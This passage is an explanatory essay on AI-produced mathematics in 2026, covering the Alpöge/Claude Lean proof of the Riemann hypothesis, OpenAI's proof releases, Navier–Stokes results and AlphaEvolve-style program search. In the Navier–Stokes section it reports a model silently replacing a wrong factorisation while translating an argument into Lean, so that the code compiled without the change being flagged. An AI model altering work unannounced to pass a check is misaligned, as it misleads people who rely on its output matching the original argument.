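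The model used the von Mangoldt function Λ instead. Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. By a standard formula, the values of Λ at the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12. Dividing by log n turns the values into probabilities. From 12, we divide by 2 with a probability of 28%, by 3 with 44%, and by 4 with 28%, and then repeat with the result. In one version by Alexeev and colleagues, the matching upward chains pass through a large n with a probability that falls short of n's weight by a fraction of only about 1.15/log n, which proves the conjecture.

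In the account by Alexeev and colleagues, the older rule for taking a number apart is deterministic and the new one is random. This casts doubt on the claim in Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) that the model dropped the usual probabilistic framing.

Both halves of the method were already known. The formula for Λ is one of the basic identities of analytic number theory. Random chains were familiar in combinatorics. David Lubell used them in 1966 for a short proof of Sperner's theorem, which limits how many subsets of a set we can choose if none contains another. Alexeev and colleagues say that their arguments can be seen as generalisations of Lubell's. For ninety years, nobody seems to have thought of building the chains from Λ.

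Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that people who worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He thinks the problem may have been easier than expected, with some kind of mental block in the way. Still, in a post about the proof on his blog, What's new, he calls it one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets. Lichtman, whose bound the model had beaten, called the argument a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

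The method soon proved useful for other problems. A similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro, also without human help, settled a second conjecture from 1966, about long chains of divisors. People and models together then found a short new proof of a theorem about primitive sets that Lichtman first proved, and a proof of a revised version of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. For the new proof of Lichtman's theorem, people contributed the downward chain and suggested two of the main estimates. A similar but larger burst of work followed the cap-set proof, which Gowers chose as his standard of originality. So the view that models only apply existing techniques is harder to defend here than for the unit distance problem, even though the ingredients were simpler.

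### Rajagopal's bound

Gowers obtained the third result in the trial of GPT-5.5 Pro that made him raise his opinion of models in May. For a set A of k whole numbers, let hA be the set of all sums of h members of A, with repeats allowed. Mel Nathanson had asked how large the members of A must be allowed to get for every possible size of hA to occur.

For h = 2, Nathanson had shown that numbers up to about 2^k are enough. In 17 minutes, the model reduced this bound to a constant times k², the best possible growth rate. Both arguments use Sidon sets, in which different pairs of members never have the same sum. Nathanson's proof in effect used the powers of 2, and the model replaced them with a well-known kind of Sidon set whose numbers are much smaller. Gowers thinks the replacement becomes obvious only after someone rewrites Nathanson's proof to show where the Sidon set is.

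Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out all the possible sizes for larger h when k is large, but his sets also contained exponentially large numbers, again because of a geometric series, such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64. He needed sets in which sums rarely coincide, but do so in a controlled number of ways. In this series, four 4s have the same sum as one 16 and three 0s, and the same happens at each level. The model first reduced the bound somewhat by what Rajagopal considers a routine modification of his work. He then asked it, through Gowers, whether much smaller numbers could replace the series. He didn't know if this was possible or how to begin.

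The model's answer starts with an h²-dissociated set u₁, u₂, …, u_r, in which two sums of up to h² members are equal only if they contain the same members the same number of times. It then adds to the set the multiple m·u of each member u, where m is at most h. Each u gives one planned coincidence, because m copies of u add up to the new member m·u. There are no unplanned coincidences, because a sum of h members of the enlarged set is also a sum of at most h² of the original members, and those sums don't coincide by accident. The new set has about half as many planned relations as a geometric series of the same size, which is enough for Rajagopal's proof to work almost unchanged.

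The members of this set are polynomial in size. Rajagopal bounded the whole construction by k^(10h³) when k is large, which is k^640 for h = 4. The true answer for h = 4 is at least on the order of k⁴, so a large gap remains between the two bounds.

Rajagopal called the idea of using h²-dissociated sets to imitate a geometric series completely original, and said he would have been proud to come up with it after a week or two. The sets themselves weren't new. Their constructions go back to James Singer in 1938 and to R. C. Bose and Sarvadaman Chowla in 1963. They had also already come up in this problem. The journal's introduction to *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, a paper on the same question, gives dissociated sets as the example in which hA is as large as possible.

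Gowers judged the result a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD thesis, but not an amazing one, because it relied so heavily on Rajagopal's work. His judgement is compatible with Rajagopal's, since an original idea can fill one gap in somebody else's proof. The model took about 39 minutes to find and check its two improvements for general h, and twice as long to write them up.

### Where the unusual step lay

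Each of the three results depends on changing a choice that earlier work had made near the start. People had kept the field fixed, removed the largest prime factor, or used a geometric series. After changing that choice, the model could do most of the remaining work with published methods. The changes are easy to state, so a one-sentence hint might have saved an expert years on the primitive-set problem, though the expert would have needed more help with the unit distance proof.

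The tools came from fields at very different distances from the problems. The breadth of a model's training data helps to explain its success with unit distances, but it doesn't explain the primitive-set proof. Analytic number theorists use the von Mangoldt function all the time, and Lichtman had been publishing on primitive sets since at least 2019. The obstacle there was a shared habit of starting with the largest prime factor. This habit was presumably present in the papers the model was trained on, and the model would have started the same way if it had simply imitated their usual opening. The Sidon sets and dissociated sets didn't come from a distant field, and Rajagopal had already worked out what kind of object his proof needed.

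This is evidence against the worry that a model must assign low probability to any step mathematicians overlooked. Its strength depends on how many attempts failed. Price's one attempt succeeded, but we don't know how many other people had tried the same problem with the same model. Failure is common. The Decoder reports that when researchers tested Aletheia, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, on 700 open problems, only 6.5% of its answers were usable. Wood also warns that a published success doesn't show how often a model has claimed a proof and been wrong.

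Even on a pessimistic guess of 1,000 failures for every success, though, the primitive-set proof would have needed about ten bits, which is within the model's effective support at 8,192 samples.

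## The Riemann proof and the mass release of results

The spring proofs were short enough that mathematicians could read them within days and soon say which steps were old. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a much more famous problem, as about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note and no readable paper. A widely repeated figure put a written version at 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said this was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

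The hypothesis concerns how regularly the primes are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and a standard formula predicts 3,104 more. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 100,000 here. Riemann connected the error to the zeta function, which starts as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers s. Each zero of the function contributes a wave to the error, and the wave grows faster if the zero's real part is larger. The hypothesis says that all the zeros have real part 1/2, except some that barely affect the error. The generalised version, which Alpöge's code also proves, similarly limits the error in counting primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 3.

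### What the Lean checks established

People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This one differed because a computer could check it. Lean does this with a small piece of code called the kernel, which tests every step against basic axioms (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

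A successful check can still mislead in two ways. First, the theorem may not mean what it seems to mean. If somebody redefined the zeta function as the constant 1, it would have no zeros, and "every zero lies on the line" would be trivially true. Second, the kernel may have a bug. In September, the security company Trail of Bits used one to make Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) says the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and that the developers have since fixed it.

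The day after Alpöge's announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
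3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas they need. An error would now have to go undetected by several independently written programs. Few human proofs even a hundredth as long have been checked so thoroughly.

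But none of this explains why the hypothesis is true or shows which steps in the proof are new. The joint statement leaves that to other mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute also requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

### Stepanov's method and the chain of lifts

Almost everything we know about how the proof came about is from Alpöge. He says it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a similar problem in arithmetic modulo a prime p, where only the remainder after division by p matters. For example, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions modulo 7. Modulo a prime p it has roughly p solutions, and the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis says that the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 7 this limit is about 5.3, and the actual difference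 is 4.

Stepanov bounds the number of solutions, N, by finding a polynomial that isn't identically zero but vanishes many times at each solution. The polynomial (x−2)³, for instance, vanishes three times at 2. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it vanishes m times at each solution, N is at most D/m. Leaving out constants, the error in this bound is about p/m + m. If p is near 10,000, the error is about 1,010 for m = 10 or m = 1,000, but about 200 for m = 100. The error is smallest when m = √p, which produces the √p in the result.

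We can show that a polynomial vanishes three times at 2 by checking that it and its first two derivatives are zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge's substitute is a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain should be.

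The transformations are theta lifts. Theta functions are infinite sums such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, with squares as the exponents, and they have a surprising amount of symmetry. Number theorists use them to turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reprints a passage in which Alpöge says that he and Claude started from a "toy setting", a simplified problem that combined two quite different ideas. He guided them to the corresponding situation for the real problem. The ideas from the toy setting then led them to try a chain of theta lifts, each imitating one repetition of a zero.

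The proof concerns the sum of the von Mangoldt function Λ, which also appeared in the primitive-set proof, over the numbers up to X. This sum stays close to X (for X = 100 it is about 94.0), and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error is never much larger than √X. Claude proposed making the chain √X lifts long, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and then asked what else the length could have been.

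Both reactions make sense. In Stepanov's method the best number of repetitions is √p, so √X is the natural guess once each lift stands for a repetition. But letting the chain grow with X at all is surprising. The unit distance disproof similarly lets the degree of the number field grow.

### Who did what

Alpöge's note includes a timeline that Claude compiled. It starts on 6 October with a determinant based on Stepanov's method, and on 20 October the work switches to Λ. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the last entry, on 16 November, reads only "GRH", for generalised Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI also released hundreds of results on 6 October, and Alpöge says he immediately recognised one of those proofs as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. If so, part of the human contribution was to recognise what another company's model had found.

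By his account, he chose the direction and found the right analogy, and Claude then made dozens of contributions as striking as the length of the chain. It also did the technical work in areas he hasn't mastered, particularly the theory of symmetric functions on larger groups. He warns that his description of those parts paraphrases a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

This account is one participant's memory of a frantic six weeks, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. He freely admits what he doesn't understand, which makes the account more believable, but nobody outside the company can confirm who had which idea.

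Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to prove the hypothesis, and Claude failed, though it found a new result about the zeta function along the way. Alpöge's later attempt may have succeeded because of his guidance, but the model he used may also have been better. On the measure that counts hints, "start from Stepanov and look for a substitute for multiplicity" could be worth many bits to a model that would otherwise have to consider every known approach.

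### Writing a long proof in pieces

A proof of this size also tests the argument that long answers are too improbable for a model to find. As in the earlier example with 20 choices, checking each piece separately lets a model keep the correct pieces and retry the rest. If one in ten of Claude's attempts at each file were correct, it would need about 1.75 million attempts to complete all 175,187 files.

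The one-in-ten figure is invented, but Anthropic's earlier work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows that models can build very large proofs this way. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof.

Mathematicians had known a proof of Fermat's theorem for about thirty years, so the agents had a rough plan to follow. For the Riemann hypothesis, somebody first had to find a strategy. Lean can't evaluate strategies, so checking a proof in pieces removes the difficulty of its length but not of finding a strategy. The limit on sampling therefore applies mainly to the unusual decisions, which may be few even in a proof of 17 million lines.

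### How much of it is known mathematics

The comparison with Fermat also shows that the number of lines is almost useless as a measure of novelty. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant to put Fermat's theorem into Lean, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the 13 million lines.

Much of the Riemann code likewise reconstructs what people already knew. The code relies directly only on Mathlib, so it had to include a full proof of any published theorem it needed that Mathlib lacked. A community project mapped the code and found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of it, according to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* from the Chinese technology site ITHome. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

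The 6.6% figure measures where the code is, not how much of the proof is new. An original lemma could be among the tools, and the final argument could mostly apply standard theorems. One deep idea may also take fewer lines than a routine calculation.

Experts who looked at the proof early remarked on its breadth. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that on a very first analysis it seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

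Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, that lists the published results the Lean code uses. In it he derives the Riemann hypothesis from three ingredients. Two are estimates, which he proves from theorems in the literature. The third, which he calls the main inequality, is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. He reduces it to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright.

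If the proof contains a new idea, it is probably somewhere behind those thirteen statements. A list of published sources can't show whether there is one, because the unit distance disproof also used mostly published ingredients and still surprised experts.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech article from 1 December, describes a later account in which Rubinstein breaks the basic argument into 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size, so if it is smaller than a million, it must be zero. Stepanov's argument has the same form, with repeated zeros in place of divisibility and degree in place of size. Number theorists have used this kind of argument since Axel Thue's work in the early twentieth century.

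On this evidence, the proof seems to connect known areas in a new way using an old kind of argument, which is roughly what people who think models lack new concepts would predict. But the evidence comes from partial guides, and the long chain of lifts may turn out to be a technique in its own right. Understanding AI concludes that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere.

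On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two broad families of number fields. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles, but the proof assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and nobody has yet confirmed that these match the published versions. If the extension is correct, the method works for more than the problem that inspired it, though the new problem is close to the original.

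### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge readily admitted that the Lean code was full of "garbage" and predicted that others would simplify it. Volunteers made the first attempt by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but this removed at most about 8% of the code, and their shortened version never compiled. The theorems used nearly all of the code, even if it was roundabout.

On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a rewritten proof with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. The new version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented one.

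Sernau disclosed only part of his method. He replaced the definitions with what they stand for, which produced one long, flat proof. He then looked for simplifications across the whole proof and wrote the result using new definitions. Badly chosen definitions can hide that two distant passages do the same thing. Some parts also needed completely different arguments. One of these let Sernau drop everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old problem about number fields. Claude wrote all the code, while the people provided direction and suggestions.

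Rubinstein found that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accept it. Even 76,000 lines may be far from the minimum, since one outside developer claimed to have used an OpenAI model to rebuild about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) suggests that AI could generally work this way, first finding any proof and then simplifying it while a computer checks every change. This would help with the worry that models organise their proofs badly, because the proofs can be reorganised later. The article also notes that a shorter Lean proof still isn't easy for people to follow.

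### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October was broader, and mathematicians have had more time to digest it. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts. Torres reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 results, which is nearly two manuscripts per result on average. Understanding AI refers to 706 "significant results" without saying what it counted. Because 706 is so close to 722, it is probably also a count of documents, which makes 377 the better figure for how many things OpenAI claimed to have proved.

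Most of the 377 came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for weeks. This is only weak evidence that the proofs were well within the model's effective support, because one prompt can start a very long computation with many failed attempts, and a list of successes doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve. Buzzard also noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the strictest Lean checks on many of the results.

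The most famous result was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the zeros lie within a fixed distance of the line where Riemann expected them. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the distance as 3/8, so no zero has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁰ to around 3 × 10¹⁷, while the full hypothesis limits it to around 10¹⁰.

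Another result in the release ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of L-functions at real numbers very close to 1. L-functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe particular kinds of primes. The generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis implies that no such zeros exist, but the separate proof has been easier to understand. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians spent the following month competing to simplify it.

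Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant version of the proof through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and said he claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI to reduce Green's version to three pages. He says the proof became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary tools. Andrew Granville, who had spent decades trying to prove the same result, found the solution more emotional in some ways than the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

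A three-page proof using fairly classical mathematics, on a problem that specialists had worked on for decades, is strong evidence that known steps can be combined into important proofs no one has written. We can be less sure that the AI's first version relied on equally simple ideas, because Green, Barreto and the models they consulted may have added their own while shortening it. Still, the shorter version suggests that a proof can at first look much more complicated than it needs to be, which is a reason to wait before judging the Riemann proof.

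### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blow-up. In September OpenAI announced that blow-up can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results that also use an outside force.

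On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a proof for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. Tao ranked the day's three results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof was readable, the Navier–Stokes paper was technically readable but still needed proper writing, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

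Experts already knew the Navier–Stokes strategy and had expected it to work. The achievement was carrying it out. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales. If each repetition is half the size of the last, it takes a quarter of the time and moves twice as fast. If the first takes one second, all of them together take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds, by which time the speed has grown without limit. The proof then shows that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

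OpenAI's September proof shows a different problem with relying on Lean. OpenAI published a paper with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the results, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't correspond.

They begin with a school-level example. Somebody claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x−1)(x+1)². The claim is true, but the factorisation is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x−1)²(x+1), without pointing out the change, and the code compiled even though the written argument was still wrong.

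In the Navier–Stokes paper they examine two estimates in detail. One bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the nearest Lean version needs m + 5. The written proof splits the function into waves and is left with a sum in which a wave of frequency k has size about 1/k³. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets 1/k⁴, so it proves a weaker estimate by a slightly different calculation. This probably makes no difference to the final theorem, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order.

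The other mismatch is more fundamental. The written estimate for the effect of pressure depends on the size of the difference between two flows. The Lean estimate also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses a different method. There is no simple way to convert the Lean estimate into the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they argue that it doesn't show the written proof is correct. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. A model that revises its translation until Lean accepts it could end up with any valid proof of the theorem, including one that repairs or replaces the original argument. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but this result concerns the hardest possible cases, and people could still match one particular paper to its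 code by hand.

### Reading a proof that a computer has already checked

Anyone can now open the Riemann proof at any lemma and confirm that it follows from the earlier ones. But checking all 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas at one minute each would take about 12 years of full-time work. Checking the compact edition at one minute per line would take around eight months, and someone who had checked every line might still be unable to explain why the proof works. ITHome reports that no mathematician has read even the compact edition in full.

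Alpöge's proof was right before anybody understood it, whereas a long proof written for people to understand can be hard to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, but nobody could be sure it was right. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

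Mathematicians are already changing how they read papers. Bryce Kerr, who wrote one of the simplified proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main idea, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck. This worked well for a proof that turned out to fit on a few pages. For the Riemann proof, the available explanations include one of 1,687 pages and one of 1,155. Both were written largely with AI, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

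These explanations bring back the problem that Bastounis and colleagues found. As Torres points out, Alpöge's release avoided it because there was no written proof that could differ from the code. Once people learn the argument from a written account, mistakes in that account matter, and checking the original code in Lean won't reveal them. Rubinstein's guide deals with this by numbering the thirteen statements it hasn't proved, so readers at least know which ones they still have to take from the Lean code.

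## Programs found by recombining code, and by search without human examples

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, which is little help to a model whose proof is half right. Many programs can be scored on how well they work. For example, we can measure how tightly a program packs circles into a square, so a slightly better program gets a slightly better score. Some researchers use such scores to let a language model, trained on human code, improve a program over thousands of attempts. Others have built systems that learn from the score alone, without human examples. Both kinds of system have searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, so we can compare what they found.

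### A language model in an evolutionary loop

The approach with language models goes back to FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. A model repeatedly rewrote a function of 10 to 20 lines, and the system kept the versions that scored best. In the cap-set problem, one of these functions produced a collection of 512 cards with eight attributes that contained no set, beating the record of 496. Only four of 140 runs found this result, according to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026). If each run used a million samples, that makes 35 million samples per success.

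AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, edits programs of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

1. A person writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The person also supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change.
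2. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, starting with easy tests so that broken programs waste little time.
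5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The language model stays the same during a run, and only the prompt changes. An edit that the model would hardly ever include in a program written from scratch may be quite likely once the prompt contains a program that lacks only that edit.

The search program behind AlphaEvolve's best-known result took 15 edits. Because the system keeps each successful edit, it can make all 15 in far fewer attempts than it would take to sample them all at once, as in the earlier example with 20 separately checked choices. But selection helps only if the score rises along the way. If two edits are useful only together, the first doesn't raise the score on its own, so selection doesn't favor it. AlphaEvolve's database therefore keeps a variety of programs, including some that aren't the current best.

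In many problems, the evolving program searches for a solution rather than being the solution itself. The evaluator gives it the best solution so far and a fixed time to improve it, such as 1,000 seconds, then scores it on the size of the improvement. One call to the language model can then start a search through millions of candidates. The final solution often comes from a series of such programs, in which early ones make large improvements and later ones refine the details.

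### Forty-eight multiplications

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, but more additions. We can treat a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

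Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because we can use the method on blocks of blocks. For matrices with about a million rows, using it on ten levels of 4×4 blocks takes 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

A method with 48 multiplications is a list of 48 products. Each product multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination of entries from the second, and contributes to some entries of the answer. Together they have 2,304 unknown coefficients, which must satisfy 4,096 equations. A standard approach is to start with random values and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve started with a simple program that does this and modified it. The evolved program adds random noise so that the search doesn't get stuck, penalises coefficients that are far from whole or half numbers, and alternately tightens and loosens a limit on their size.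 The evaluator then rounds the coefficients and checks that the result is exact.

People who train neural networks know all these tricks. Combining them led to a list of products that nobody involved had seen, and to improved methods for 14 matrix sizes in total.

There is an obvious objection, because people had known methods with 48 or fewer multiplications for decades. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd used the identity

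a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so we can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two mixed products, each of the four rows of the first matrix needs two products of its own, and so does each of the four columns of the second. That makes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970.

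But the identity assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers and usually false of matrices. We therefore can't use these methods on blocks, and the saving at higher levels disappears. Novikov and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and it is a good answer. But the record then applies only to methods that work on blocks, so the achievement is narrower than "the first improvement in 56 years" may suggest. Mathematicians who later studied the algorithm also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

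Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon combined the machine's algorithm with known symmetries to get a more useful one that doesn't need complex numbers, described in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two matrices doesn't change their product. Doing this systematically changes the coefficients in all 48 products but not the number of products. Dumas and colleagues found matrices that turn all the coefficients into ordinary fractions. Their version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version intended to be more accurate.

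### Better constructions for open problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involve finding an object that is as large, small or evenly spread as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others.

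One of the problems concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, with coordinates taken modulo a prime p, there are p³ points, and the goal is to find the smallest Kakeya set. The researchers scored each program on many large primes at once to encourage a general rule. AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives a set of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

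The improvement is small, since the first two terms match an earlier result. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was also very similar to a published one, although the researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper. They think people could have found the set by trial and error, but that it would have taken a lot of time.

A hint helped AlphaEvolve considerably on a related problem about Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When the number of coordinates q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve first found sets that leave out around q·log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it soon found such sets. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of omitted points from around 94,000 to about a million. AlphaEvolve was apparently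 already capable of finding the better sets, though the hint may also have helped the model recall a construction from the literature.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding "the right combination of standard ideas", but probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. They also got much better results when an expert on the problem wrote the prompt. Their conclusion is close to the third view, but they reached it using 2025 models, before the proofs of 2026.

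The results of 2026 vary in how well outsiders can check them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of points for which every two-colouring of the lines between them contains a certain pattern. One colouring without the pattern is enough to prove a lower bound. For example, if the sides of a pentagon are red and its diagonals are blue, no triangle has a single colour, so forcing one takes at least six points.

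The same post mentions better bounds for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. These bounds appear to continue earlier work in which AlphaEvolve found and verified structures that show certain problems are hard to solve even approximately (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025, *AI as a research partner*). We have to rely on Google's word for other results in the post, such as an unusual circuit design that the company is building into its next AI chips.

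Circle packing is easier to judge. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a loop of about 400 lines of Python in which Claude Fable 5.1 repeatedly proposed new packing programs. The loop broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, and using the model cost $27.72. A separate program checked the packings with zero tolerance, and Packomania accepted them. Nobody had published these packings before, but a record packing doesn't have to involve a new idea.

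### How much of this is recombination

When a loop finds a record, the result may be due to the language model's knowledge of human code, or mostly to the search. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares the two on codes that protect quantum computers from errors. One measure is the number of protected units of information in the best codes, summed over eight sizes. A genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, reached 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations. Programs evolved by the language model reached 704 with 213,000 evaluations.

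But a code that holds a lot of information can still protect it badly. At two sizes where the language model failed, a second genetic algorithm found working codes, but they scored at most 4.0 on a measure that takes protection into account, compared with 12.0 for the language model's code. The comparison isn't quite fair to either method, because the genetic algorithm with the high total received no feedback about protection, and the language model's feedback was too optimistic. Still, blind search in a well-chosen space can clearly beat a model trained on a great deal of human code, at least on a simple score.

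The combinations are also usually short. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The best program was a median of six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks, and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings.

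Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their settings with a standard method, using 24 tests each. This did at least as well as the rest of the run in 13 of 15 cases. Changes to a program's structure were more likely than other edits to improve the score, but the models made them less often. These runs had only 100 iterations, so AlphaEvolve's longer runs may well build longer combinations. But a higher score is weak evidence of a new combination unless somebody checks what changed in the program.

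### Search without human examples

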